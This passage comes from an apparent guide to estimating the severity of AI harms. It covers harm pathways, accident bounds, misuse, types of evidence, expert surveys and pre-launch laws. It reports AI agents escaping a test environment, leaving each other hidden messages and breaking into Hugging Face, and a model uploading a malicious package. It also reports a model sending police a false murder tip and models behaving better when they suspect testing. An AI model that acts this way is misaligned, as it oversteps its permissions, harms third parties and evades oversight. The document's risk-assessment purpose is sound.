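The cut-off of 1 in 100,000 is a choice. The FAA uses it for government property but uses 1 in 10 million for the public, because it considers that the government accepts more risk in supporting launches than uninvolved people do. The same reasoning applies to AI, since many of the people an AI system could hurt never chose to use it. But very few assessors could defend a claim that an AI accident has a chance of less than 1 in 10 million, so the stricter cut-off would exclude almost nothing. They might sometimes be able to defend a claim that the chance is below 1 in 100,000.

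### The procedure

With the rule written down, the estimate takes five steps:

1. Describe the system as it will actually run. This covers the model, its tools, what it may change without asking, how fast it acts, and how many people or machines its actions can reach.
2. List the harm pathways, working forwards from what the system can do and backwards from the harms that would matter most.
3. Assume that the safeguards fail. Any check that the safety case relies on counts as a safeguard, including a pharmacist who approves the agent's orders. More distant defences, such as the hospital that treats a poisoned patient, stay in at their present strength.
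4. Put an upper bound on the harm from each pathway, and write down where every number came from.
5. Apply the cut-off and take the worst outcome that survives. Keep the excluded pathways on file, with reasons, so that reviewers can disagree with them.

Similarly, Wisakanto and colleagues finish by reporting the highest risk level among the scenarios they assess, because an average would let many mild scenarios hide a dangerous one. When team members still disagree after comparing their reasons, they keep the highest estimate.

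An estimate without safeguards is only a starting point, though. The Inquiry also criticised officials for taking the large number of illnesses and deaths in the influenza scenario as given and planning to cope with them, with too little thought about preventing them. An AI developer could make the same mistake by recording a frightening number and then not changing the system to reduce it.

### Finding the pathways

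An assessor is most likely to miss something in step 2, and Wisakanto and colleagues offer several techniques for it. They sort a system's properties into capabilities (what it can do), domain knowledge (such as pharmacology or computer security) and "affordances" (the inputs, permissions and surroundings that let it act). A fourth category covers the areas of life that the harm affects.

In what they call bottleneck analysis, the assessor takes one property at a time and raises it to the highest level that is plausible for this system, while holding the others fixed. The question is what new harm becomes possible. Take an agent that can only renew prescriptions:

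- If its knowledge of pharmacology improves, not much changes, because it still can't do anything except renew.
- If it gains permission to alter doses, the methotrexate error becomes possible.
- If it moves from one clinic to a national chain, each error stays the same size but can reach far more patients.

Because permissions and reach matter most here, the assessor should examine closely how either might grow. The plausible maximum accounts for how someone might reconfigure the system, so the analysis should include a permission that an administrator could switch on next week.

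Raising one property at a time misses harms that require two, so assessors using the framework also examine properties in pairs. Suppose the agent can change doses and answer patients' messages. A patient asks why a weekly tablet has become a daily one. The agent checks the same faulty record that led it to change the dose and replies that the new dose is correct. The patient would have been more likely to catch the mistake if the agent had only one of these abilities.

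Another technique separates harms of incompetence from harms of competence. In a harm of incompetence, the system tries to do what people want and fails, as when it gets a dose wrong. In a harm of competence, it succeeds at something people don't want. For example, an agent told to reduce a hospital's drug bill might succeed by moving patients off expensive drugs that they need. A team that builds a product for one purpose will tend to list only harms of incompetence, because those are what accuracy tests measure. Wisakanto and colleagues expect harms of competence to be larger, and although this is a forecast that hasn't been shown to be true, it is a good reason to include them in the list.

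Some of the worst pathways combine the two. For example, if an agent writes fluent, well-organised notes, its wrong doses will look as carefully chosen as its right ones.

The assessor then traces how each harm could spread. They can start with an error, such as a misread record, and follow it to the order, the pharmacy and the patient. They can also start with the harm, such as hundreds of deaths in a month, and ask what would have to be true for it to happen. Many patients would have to be on a dangerous drug, the same error would have to reach most of them, and nobody could have noticed that the deaths were connected. Each condition raises a question that somebody can answer, such as whether every hospital receives a software update on the same day.

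Harm can grow between the steps in a few recurring ways, known in the framework as propagation operators. In its example of a biased diagnostic system, small harms add up as more patients pass through ("accrual"), other hospitals adopt similar models with the same bias ("correlation"), and doctors change their habits to rely on the system ("entrainment"). For the prescription agent, entrainment might mean that pharmacists who have seen 5,000 correct orders stop reading new ones carefully.

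These techniques are useful prompts, but there is little evidence so far on how well they work. When the paper appeared, the accompanying workbook was an alpha version in its first user tests. Specialists from other high-risk fields had responded well to the approach, but future studies still had to examine how many hazards assessors find with it and how consistent their results are.

### A bound for accidents

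Many accidents with automated systems consist of one error repeated until somebody stops it. A simple multiplication gives the size of such an accident:

*harm = actions per day × days until stopped × share of actions that are faulty × harm per faulty action*

The estimated harm cannot exceed the number of people or the value of the assets exposed. The estimate is an upper bound only if every input is at the top of its credible range, because typical inputs give the harm from a typical accident.

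Suppose the prescription agent makes 10,000 changes a day across a large hospital group, and 2% of wrong doses are fatal. Its developer thinks that 1% of changes might be wrong during a bad period, and that monitoring would catch the problem in three days. The estimate is then 10,000 × 3 × 0.01 × 0.02, or 6 deaths.

A faulty update could make the agent misread one field in the patient's record, so that a fifth of all changes are wrong in the same way. The orders would look normal, and the patients would fall ill gradually and in different hospitals. If 30 days passed before anyone connected the cases, there would be 10,000 × 30 × 0.20 × 0.02, or 1,200, deaths.

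| Share of changes that are faulty | Stopped after 3 days | Stopped after 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6 deaths | 60 deaths |
| 20% | 120 deaths | 1,200 deaths |

On the sample scale, 6 deaths would put the agent in class 4. 1,200 deaths would put it in class 5, whether the organisation starts that class at 50 deaths or at 1,000, and the review would then have to include an attempt to defeat the safeguards. The agent was judged to be class 4 without any figure for how many changes it would make, and that class is too low at 10,000 changes a day.

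To check whether the larger accident is credible, suppose the assessor gives the faulty update a 1 in 50 chance of going live in a given year, a 1 in 20 chance that its errors look like ordinary orders, and a 1 in 10 chance that nobody connects the illnesses for a month. Multiplied together, these give a chance of 1 in 10,000 a year, which is above the cut-off. The three figures are guesses, but even if the assessor halves them all, the result is 1 in 80,000, which is still above the cut-off.

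The rule excludes some outcomes, such as every change being wrong for a whole year. The formula would give 73,000 deaths for that case, but 10,000 wrong doses a day would overwhelm the hospitals' wards within the first weeks, and somebody would switch the agent off even if the developer's monitoring failed.

An estimate of inherent severity should count the days it would take people outside the developer to notice and act. The three-day figure should be left out because it depends on the developer's monitoring, which is itself a safeguard. The count should also continue until the harm ends, which may be well after someone switches off the agent, because patients may have a month's supply of tablets at home.

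The cap can matter just as much. The larger accident involves 60,000 faulty changes. If only 25,000 of the group's patients take the affected drugs, some patients must receive more than one faulty change, and if 2% of them die, the bound drops to 500 deaths. That is still class 5 if class 5 starts at 50 deaths, but class 4 if class 5 starts at 1,000.

The Knight Capital accident is useful for checking whether an upper bound on harm is in a sensible range, and it didn't take an advanced system to cause it. The trading firm put faulty code into use on 1 August 2012. According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), the code sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. That is about 1,500 orders a second, with an average loss of roughly $115 each. An assessor who looked at one bad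 order would have seen no cause for concern. One who expected somebody to stop the system within the hour would have been correct, but would still have underestimated the severity.

In July 2024 a faulty configuration update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows machines. The same paper cites an estimate of at least $2 billion in losses in the UK alone. British officials later drew on the outage when they added "digital resilience failure" to the 2026 risk register. The harm was so large because one supplier could change millions of computers at once, and the speed of any single machine hardly mattered.

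The paper's reviewers count losses above $1 billion, or 100 to 1,000 deaths, as severe. The CrowdStrike outage exceeds that threshold on British losses alone, while Knight's losses fall below it. The reviewers use both cases to dispute the idea that an AI system would need exceptional stealth to do severe harm, since in each case a single change went through a trusted channel and the ordinary checks failed. If an agent can act as fast as Knight's software or reach as many machines as CrowdStrike's, its assessor should be able to explain any estimate far below the losses in those cases.

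### Misuse of a general-purpose model

The accident formula counts the system's own actions, but the harm from people misusing a general-purpose model depends on how many of them try, what the model adds to their abilities, and what defences they meet. Wisakanto and colleagues break the probability of harm from misuse into three parts: the chance that the capability exists, the chance that someone misuses it if it does, and the chance that the misuse leads to harm. These correspond loosely to the British questions about capability, intent and vulnerability. They help the assessor decide whether to keep a pathway in the assessment, and the assessor then has to estimate how much harm it could cause.

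A hypothetical model writes convincing scam messages, and each criminal group using it contacts 100,000 people a month. The model raises the share of people who pay from 1 in 10,000 to 5 in 10,000, which adds 40 victims per group per month. These victims lose $5,000 each on average, and 1 in 100 loses a home or a business.

A developer that hosts the model on its own computers can withdraw it. This estimate assumes that the model's filters fail, that 20 groups use it, and that two months pass before complaints from banks and the police lead the developer to act. The model then adds 1,600 victims and $8 million in losses, and 16 people lose a home or business, which is a class 3 outcome.

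Suppose the developer instead publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained program. Anyone can then run a copy, and nobody can withdraw the weights. If 500 groups use the model for the scam, and banks and phone companies need a year to adapt, the model adds 240,000 victims and $1.2 billion in losses, and 2,400 people lose a home or business. This harm falls in class 4. The model and the scam are the same in both cases, but publication multiplies the number of attackers by 25 and the time they have by six.

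Every figure in this example is less certain than in the accident case. The number of attackers is a guess about other people's decisions, and the length of time depends on institutions that the developer doesn't control. The baseline is also easy to abuse, because a developer can argue that criminals would have done as much harm without the model, which reduces the added harm to zero. Recording the total harm next to the added harm helps a reviewer see how much the estimate depends on that argument. The estimate will also go out of date quickly. UK officials assess attacks over two years, and accidents and natural hazards over five, because malicious threats can change much faster.

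Fraud is also a fairly mild example. Help with a mass-casualty attack would be far worse, and including it raises again the objection that a severity-based scale puts every general-purpose model in the top class.

Assessors can avoid that by estimating each pathway separately for each form of release. A pathway to a mass-casualty weapon is complete only if the model supplies something the attackers lack. Wisakanto and colleagues accept arguments from inability here: if there is evidence that the system lacks a capability that the pathway requires, the assessor can lower its likelihood, and in a clear case can exclude it. For our hypothetical model, the result might look like this, assuming that its developer also makes hospital software and its engineers use the model to maintain it:

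| Pathway | Used only inside the company | Hosted for customers | Weights published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scam messages | Excluded: no evidence of intent among staff | Class 3 | Class 4 |
| Help with a mass-casualty weapon | Excluded: the model lacks a necessary capability | Excluded for the same reason | Class 5, unless there is evidence that further training could not add the capability |
| Faults in the hospital software | Class 4 | Class 4 | Class 4 |
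| Overall | Class 4 | Class 4 | Class 5 |

The last column includes the weapon pathway again because outsiders can train published weights further. The assessor therefore has to consider what the model could do after more training as well as what it can do now. Publication is also irreversible, so the assessor should resolve any doubts about that column before release.

Under this method, a frontier model that can supply the missing step will still be rated class 5, the top class, in at least the last two columns, as it should be. The table then shows reviewers which pathway led to that rating and shows the developer whether a narrower release would lower it.

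### Errors that make the estimate too low

Assessors often estimate the average case instead of the worst credible one, because most test results describe the average. If the accident that kills 1,200 patients has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening each year, it causes an average of 0.12 deaths a year, or about one every eight years. An assessor who saw only that average might put the agent in class 3. The FAA similarly warns in its report to Congress on rockets that the average number of casualties gives no indication of the potential for extreme loss.

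Safeguards are easy to count twice. Suppose a team assumes that pharmacists would catch 90% of the wrong doses, which cuts 1,200 deaths to 120, and that they would raise the alarm after 3 days instead of 30, which leaves 12. Later, someone working out the residual risk takes off another 90% for pharmacist review and gets about one. Pharmacist review now appears to prevent nearly all the deaths, partly because the estimate counts the same caught errors twice. Writing the assumed safeguards next to each number makes double counting much easier to spot.

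Another common mistake is to treat copies of a system as if they failed independently. Imagine 200 hospitals that each run their own copy of a smaller prescription agent. Each hospital estimates a worst case of 6 deaths and puts its copy in class 4. The copies share a model and receive the same updates, so one fault could cause all 200 accidents in the same month, killing 1,200 people. The chance of that would be negligible if the faults were independent. A hospital assessing only its own copy would miss this shared risk, so the supplier has to estimate the worst case for all the copies together.

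Internal use gets overlooked because it sounds small. Google DeepMind wrote its safety case for the "internal deployment" of a model, and *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* found it unclear whether that meant some of DeepMind's own staff or the whole of Google. Google has about 185,000 employees and runs Android, Chrome, Search and Gmail, so the two readings could give very different severity estimates. The assessor has to trace where the model's work ends up. If engineers use a model to edit a web browser's code, everyone who uses the browser is exposed, even if only a dozen employees have access to the model.

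## What evidence supports a severity estimate

A severity estimate often depends on one or two claims about what a system can do. In the misuse example, the hosted model was rated below class 5 because it lacked a capability that a mass-casualty weapon requires. If that claim is wrong, the class is too low, and the review may not be thorough enough to find the mistake.

Assessors have seven main kinds of evidence for such claims, and most of them tend to make the estimate too low:

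| Evidence | What it can establish | Usual error |
|---|---|---|
| Capability evaluation | The system can do a task under test conditions | Too low on ability, though easy tasks can make it too high |
| Uplift study | How much a model helped certain people with a certain task | Too low once models and users improve |
| Adversarial testing | A safeguard can fail | Too low |
| Incident records | A harm has happened at least once | Too low for rare, new or unreported harms |
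| Comparison with earlier models | How far the new system differs from a known one | Too low when abilities or behaviour change suddenly |
| Expert judgement | What informed people expect where nobody has data | Either way, but AI risk specialists may go too high |
| Quantitative risk model | Which assumptions the estimate depends on | Either way, by large factors |

Agreement between several kinds of evidence is less reassuring than it looks, because many of the errors lead evaluators to underestimate harm. For example, a weak test, a clean incident record and a harmless predecessor can all fail to reveal the same danger.

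### Capability evaluations

A capability evaluation can prove that a system is able to do a task, but a failed test doesn't prove that it is unable to. Testers with better prompts, better tools or more time might get the model to succeed, so the result gives only a lower bound on the model's ability.

Suppose testers run a dangerous task 100 times and the model fails every time. If the attempts are independent, a true success rate of up to about 3% is still consistent with that result, at 95% confidence. At a 3% success rate, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. To show the rate is below 1 in 1,000, the testers would need about 3,000 failures in a row.

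Weak elicitation is usually a bigger problem than too few attempts. Elicitation means bringing out a model's full ability, for example with better prompts, extra training or more computing time. Bengio and colleagues note that improvements increasingly come from techniques developers apply after a model's initial training. A developer can therefore make a model more capable after the safety tests without building a new one. A customer can do the same by adding scaffolding, which is software that gives the model tools, memory or other models to work with.

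Sometimes the extra ability comes from a source nobody planned. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that AI agents meant to work separately had found ways to leave each other messages. By pooling their work and computing power, they achieved far more than any one might have alone. Scores for single agents would have understated what the group could do.

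### Tests that a model recognises

Testers also have to assume that a model behaves the same way in tests as in real use. Bengio and colleagues found that models now more often distinguish between the two, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected. According to Upstox, Claude Opus 4.6 reasoned about whether it was being tested and generally complied more with safety expectations when it suspected it was. Its developer, Anthropic, called the effect moderate and did not think it masked important problems.

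A model can also mistake real systems for a simulation. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models were told that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it on. Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it wasn't, and uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, which fifteen outside systems then installed.

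Anthropic then rebuilt the situation as a test. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and two newer models did so in roughly 30%. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated, so the test doesn't establish how often those models would attack a real target.

Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release auditing had given no warning of misalignment this severe, meaning behaviour this far from what the developer intended. Anthropic had never tried an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and that could not be solved within the permitted scope.

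A severity estimate shouldn't depend on a model's good behaviour in tests. If a system has the ability and permissions to cause a harm, the estimate should include that harm, even if the model declined every time it was tested. The model's tendency to decline is a safeguard, so it should be counted when estimating residual risk, which is the risk that remains after safeguards.

### Uplift studies

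An uplift study can show whether people manage to use the information a model can provide, which a test of the model alone can't. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public laboratory trial of this kind. The trial gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to work on five tasks that together stand in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. It randomly assigned 77 participants to have the internet and the leading AI models of mid-2025, without safety classifiers, and the other 76 to have the internet alone.

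Only four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed all three core tasks. On the easiest task, growing cells, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the others, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance (P = 0.059). The difference was significant among the 128 people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions. Completion was also higher in the AI group at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

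Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is consistent with AI having cut the success rate by about a quarter or having more than doubled it. A developer could truthfully report "no significant uplift" and still mislead readers into thinking the trial had ruled out a large increase. An assessor who wants an upper bound should start from 2.62.

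That figure applies only to mid-2025 models and people with four hours of training in how to use them. The models often gave participants wrong DNA sequences and reagents, and both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource. Better models or more practised users could overcome some of these problems. But the trial gave everyone a fully equipped laboratory, so a real novice might succeed less often than the participants did.

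Computer-based studies are easier to run but leave out laboratory work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) had 10 novices from fields such as English and philosophy answer written questions over two months, and 47 with technical backgrounds do longer coding tasks, typically one each. A study like this can show whether AI helps someone plan an experiment or analyse data, but not whether that person could carry out physical steps such as keeping cells alive in a dish.

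### Adversarial testing

In adversarial testing, people attack a system's safeguards or look for inputs that make it misbehave. A successful attack proves that a safeguard can fail, but testers who don't succeed have shown only that they didn't find a way in the time they had. Ten testers working for two weeks spend about 800 hours. If 5,000 members of the public each try for an hour on launch day, they will spend about six times as long.

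Developers also use such tests to show that their safeguards work, but those results are easy to misapply. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI found that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with the software and instructions of the public ChatGPT. This finding is relevant to ChatGPT's residual risk, but it shouldn't lower the estimate of inherent severity. It is also weak evidence about internal tests that run without those protections, as the ones in July did.

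Tests on past incidents probably also overstate how well a safeguard works. OpenAI reported that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, but it had improved its monitors using what it learned from the investigation. Anthropic tested its new monitors on three of its incidents, and those that read a model's written reasoning missed the Mythos 5 case because the reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated.

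### Incident records

A single incident shows that a pathway to harm is possible, but the absence of recorded incidents shows much less, especially for a new system. Incident records are still good for finding pathways that a development team would leave out. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović et al., 2025) compared the risks that developers and researchers write about with 869 incidents in a public database. Malicious use and misinformation made up the largest share of the incidents, but both groups gave them too little attention. Developers who described risks wrote mostly about technical problems such as bias. Of 64,116 model descriptions with a risk section, about 85% had no real content in that section.

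The database relies on press reports, so it will tend to miss harms that journalists don't notice. If a prescription agent gave slightly wrong doses to patients in 50 towns, the press might not report it. Early records can also be incomplete. The OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), an incident entry with an AI-generated summary, says that nobody stole customer data. Five weeks later, OpenAI reported that its agents had obtained limited private data and copied some private test data into a public dataset. The two accounts may be compatible, but an assessor who read only the first would record a milder incident.

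Companies' own records also have gaps. Anthropic found three of its four break-ins by searching roughly 141,000 transcripts. It did not find the fourth, from January 2026, until August. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts then found no others of similar severity.

### Would an estimate have included the Hugging Face breach?

The breach began with a test called ExploitGym, in which models break into software to retrieve a hidden answer. Before the incident, 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model. Agents stuck on those tasks looked for the answers elsewhere. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release.

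The agents had been exchanging messages through a shared software server since May. In July they used flaws in that server to reach the internet, found login details that Hugging Face users had exposed, and gained administrator access to several groups of Hugging Face's servers. They also took over one of OpenAI's own research clusters. Most of the agents had the correct answers by then but kept going because they had misjudged how OpenAI would grade the test.

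An assessor working in April could have foreseen the outcome, because the test required models to attack software, and if its isolation failed, they might well attack somebody else's. The route to that outcome was much harder to predict. An assessor who listed only harms whose full route they could describe would probably have left this one out, which is a good reason to work backwards from harms as well as forwards from abilities.

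Assessors could also easily have mistaken the isolated test environment, a safeguard that could fail, for a fixed feature of the system. There might even have been no estimate, because the model was still in training and testing, and an organisation that assesses systems before first deployment would have planned the work for later. For a model that can attack computers, the estimate has to come before anyone runs such tests.

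The incident also shows how long a company can take to stop a problem. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several signs. One internal team saw agents using the message board and the internet in late May, about eight weeks before OpenAI shut the activity down. The developer of the prescription agent expected to catch a fault in three days, and it would need strong evidence that it would be so much faster.

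An assessor should record what the agents' access would have allowed as well as what they did with it. OpenAI said the events didn't affect its customers' data or its products, but the agents were looking for test answers, and an attacker with the same access might have wanted something else.

### Would it have included a false murder tip?

The cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) required much less skill. Claude models exploited a basic flaw to run commands on a server, submitted forms they shouldn't have, accessed data that required a fee or an access token, and used link shorteners to get around a limit on one of their tools. Some of the websites involved belonged to American federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal.

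While working through example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. It wrote that it remembered seeing someone who matched the description, although the page described no suspect. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reported that the model's instructions prohibited logging in and sharing personal information, but not submitting forms. The tip arrived on 18 July and went to spam. Anthropic found it on 28 September.

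A team that listed only dangerous capabilities would have missed this, because filling in a web form takes no special ability. Listing permissions would have given the team a better chance, because it could have gone fairly easily from "can submit forms on any live website" to "can send false information to the police". The worst credible outcome might be a wrongful imprisonment, which would be class 3 on the sample scale, even though the actual harm was close to nothing.

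Records of such cases may now improve. Ghaffary reported in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* that American officials were requiring AI companies to notify the parties affected by security incidents.

### Comparison with earlier models

Developers can argue that a new model is only slightly more capable than one already in use, which has done no serious harm. This comparison takes little work, and it's informative if developers ran the same tests on both models under the same conditions. But small improvements compound. If each version is 10% better than the last, the tenth new version is 2.6 times as good as the original. Developers should therefore compare the new model with the last one that somebody assessed in full.

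Behaviour is even harder to extrapolate than ability. Anthropic found that biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence to justify carrying on, had generally declined across its models, but Mythos 5 did worse than the trend would suggest. OpenAI's research model was responsible for most of the Hugging Face breach, although it was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already named publicly. The predecessor's record may also look clean only because nobody has searched it properly.

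### Expert judgement

Where there is no data, assessors have to ask experts. The largest recent expert survey on the severity of AI harms is by Saeri and colleagues. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. It ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 of the 272 experts completed all three.

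Each expert divided 100 percentage points among the five severity levels to show how likely they thought each level of harm was over the next five years. They did this for up to 24 kinds of risk, skipping those outside their expertise. They estimated each risk once assuming that governments and companies carry on as they are, and once assuming that governments and companies also take practical, cost-effective precautions.

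| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | With precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% (95% interval 16.9 to 26.4) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1 to 27.5) | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% (12.1 to 24.8) | 11% |
| Competition between developers | 16.6% (12.0 to 21.6) | 7% |

On average, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe under business as usual. With precautions, five risks stayed above 10% and all 24 stayed above 5%.

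"Catastrophe" included financial losses above $100 billion, so the 21.5% figure is not the chance of a million deaths. The intervals show the uncertainty in the panel's average, and individual opinions varied more. Saeri and colleagues found that experts disagreed most about the probability of the catastrophic level, particularly for risks with no historical record, such as misaligned AI.

The averages may also be too high. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may worry about it more than their colleagues do, and these experts rated only their own fields. Specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than forecasters with proven records do. Participants in forecasting tournaments have given probabilities of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, but for a far worse catastrophe, one that kills at least around 800 million people.

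The survey's percentages describe the effects of AI in general, so no one should use them for a particular system. Its question format is more useful. Suppose five reviewers each divide 100 points among the classes for the prescription agent. Four of them give class 5 two points, and the fifth gives it 40. The fifth reviewer may have noticed a pathway that the others missed. The team should find out before averaging the scores, because the average of just under 10 would look like mild concern from all five.

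### Quantitative risk models

A risk model breaks a harm into parts that are easier to estimate. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, did this for nine kinds of cyberattack. The project came from SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, with several outside collaborators. Each model has the same basic form:

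*expected yearly loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success*

The researchers began with an estimate for attackers who make little or no use of AI. They then asked how each part of that estimate would change if attackers had an AI system able to solve particular tasks from two hacking benchmarks. Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts they approached agreed to do this for one scenario, a ransomware attack on a small or medium-sized business. Each expert had to give about 50 best guesses, with ranges and reasons, and then revise them after a discussion. To cover all nine scenarios, the researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to play five different experts, and one human expert checked its answers for implausible values.

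A simulation combined the experts' answers by drawing thousands of random values from the ranges they gave. The AI systems of October 2025 raised the expected loss in seven of the nine scenarios. The expected loss rose significantly further if AI could reliably do every task in the benchmarks. This second case is probably the better guide to the kind of model that broke into Hugging Face. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

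The experts differed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, than about probabilities. Experts whose estimates were far from the group's average should have been less certain, but the correlation between that distance and their stated uncertainty ranged from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38. Some experts were probably much too confident. One gave a figure that was a third of the starting value, which they had apparently ignored.

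The simulated experts' probability estimates were close to the humans', but their quantity estimates were up to 70% lower. Three of the four parts of the formula are quantities, so if all three were 70% too low, the final figure would be about 1/37 of the correct one.

Better data would improve severity estimates, but little is available. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) points out that many organisations keep their breaches private, that attacks spread between connected systems, and that models built on past data soon go out of date because attackers adapt. Unreported breaches and the spread of attacks between systems will usually make an estimate too low.

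A model like this is still worth building for a class 4 or 5 system because it lets reviewers see which number they disagree about. But its main result is an average, so an assessor choosing a severity class should instead look at the upper end of the simulated losses and check which assumptions produce them.

### How far assessors agree

In both studies, the experts disagreed most about extreme or open-ended quantities, and a severity class depends on a quantity of this kind. A single assessor can also change its position, as Anthropic did in 2026. In July, it described its first three break-ins as closer to operational failures, because the models seemed to believe they were in a simulation. By September, after more analysis, it considered them serious cases of misalignment and said they had changed its view of how severe the consequences could be.

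Neither study measured how often two teams using the same written scale would put a system in the same class. An organisation can measure this itself by having two teams classify the same 20 systems. The overall rate of agreement can be misleading, because if 16 of the systems are obviously class 1, the teams could disagree about the other four and still agree 80% of the time. It is more important to measure how often the teams agree on the difficult systems, and how many classes apart they are when they differ.

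Many organisations then enter the ratings in a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood along one side and severity along the other. A matrix is quick to read, but it can put risks in the wrong order. Suppose one likelihood band runs from 1% to 10%, the next runs from 10% to 50%, and a single severity band covers 1 to 99 deaths. The matrix would rank an 11% chance of two deaths above a 9% chance of 90 deaths, even though the expected number of deaths is about 37 times greater for the second risk.

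Wide bands, like those in the Delphi survey, also hide large differences in harm. Some matrices multiply the likelihood and severity ratings, so an almost certain but trivial harm (5 × 1) gets the same score as a very unlikely catastrophe (1 × 5), and presumably the same amount of attention. Severity classes avoid the multiplication but still have wide bands, so the record should always include the estimated number and its range next to the class.

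### Choosing a class when the evidence is uncertain

When the evidence doesn't settle which of two classes a system belongs in, the choice should depend on what each mistake would cost. Suppose a class 4 review costs $300,000 more than a class 3 review. If the system really belongs in class 4, the fuller review would prevent $30 million of harm on average. The fuller review is then worth its cost if there is more than a 1% chance that the system belongs in class 4:

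*break-even chance = extra cost of the fuller review ÷ harm it would prevent if the higher class is right*

This is why evidence for a lower class should meet a higher standard. A developer claiming class 3 has to show that the chance of class 4 is below 1%, while someone arguing for class 4 only has to show that it is above 1%. If waiting for the fuller review also deprived patients of benefits worth $2.7 million, the break-even chance would rise from 1% to 10%.

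In practice, an organisation could ask for the following:

- To move a system up a class, one credible demonstration, one relevant incident, or one stated pathway that the written rule doesn't exclude.
- To move it down, at least two kinds of evidence with different weaknesses, from testers who tried hard to bring out the system's ability and had somebody outside the project check their work. The evidence should also have an expiry date.

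Some developers have already taken precautions without proof that their models could cause severe harm. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

A safety buffer turns the same reasoning into a fixed margin. If class 5 starts at 50 deaths and the organisation's assessors typically differ by a factor of three, any estimate above about 17 deaths should go in class 5. A buffer can also apply to test scores. Suppose a model would be dangerous at a 60% success rate, the test could be wrong by 10 points, and better tools might add another 15 before the next assessment. The developer should then treat a model that scores 35% or more as dangerous.

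The buffer should cover only uncertainty that the estimate doesn't already include. If the assessor has already put every input at the top of its credible range, adding a large buffer counts the same uncertainty twice, and a cautious reviewer may then add a third margin.

Classifying systems too high takes reviewers' time away from the systems that need it most. It also delays useful products, and staff who regularly see harmless systems in class 5 may stop taking the label seriously. A developer who thinks a class is too high should therefore be able to pay for a better test and have the buffer reduced if the result is more precise. Otherwise, the easiest way to get a lower class is to argue for a looser scale.

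## What the law requires before launch

As of December 2026, few laws require someone independent to examine an AI system before its first use. More laws require the developer to classify the system, publish information about it, or hire an auditor once a year. The table covers the main rules written specifically for AI. An organisation also has to check its sector's older laws, because a system like the prescription agent may need a medical regulator's approval whatever the AI laws require.

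| Rule and what triggers it | Who classifies | Who reviews | Must review come before launch? | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: a use on the Act's list, such as hiring | The provider | Usually the provider; an outside body for some biometric systems | Yes | Yes, from 2 December 2027 |
| EU AI Act: AI in regulated products | The provider, under product law | An outside body, where product law calls for one | Yes | Yes, from 2 August 2028 |
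| EU Code of Practice: general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | The developer or the European Commission | External evaluators, with two exceptions | Yes | Only on companies that sign |
| White House accord: frontier models | The company | An external auditor | No | No |
| Executive Order 14409: advanced hacking ability | The National Security Agency | The federal government | Yes, if the developer takes part | No |
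| FRONTIER Act: computing power and company size | Nobody; thresholds decide | An auditor, and a licensed verifier for the largest companies | No | Not law |
| Illinois SB 315: computing power and revenue | Nobody; thresholds decide | An outside auditor, yearly | No | Yes; audits from 2028 |
| California SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act: computing power and revenue | Nobody; thresholds decide | Nobody has to | No | Yes; New York's from 2027 |
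| Canada's federal directive: automated government decisions | The department, by questionnaire | Outside experts, except at the lowest level | Yes | Yes, on federal departments |
| US memorandum M-25-21: "high-impact" federal uses | The agency | Someone in the agency who did not develop the system | Yes | Yes, on federal agencies, with waivers |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act: "high-impact" uses | The provider, who may ask the ministry | Nobody has to | Only the classification | Yes |

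### The European Union's high-risk systems

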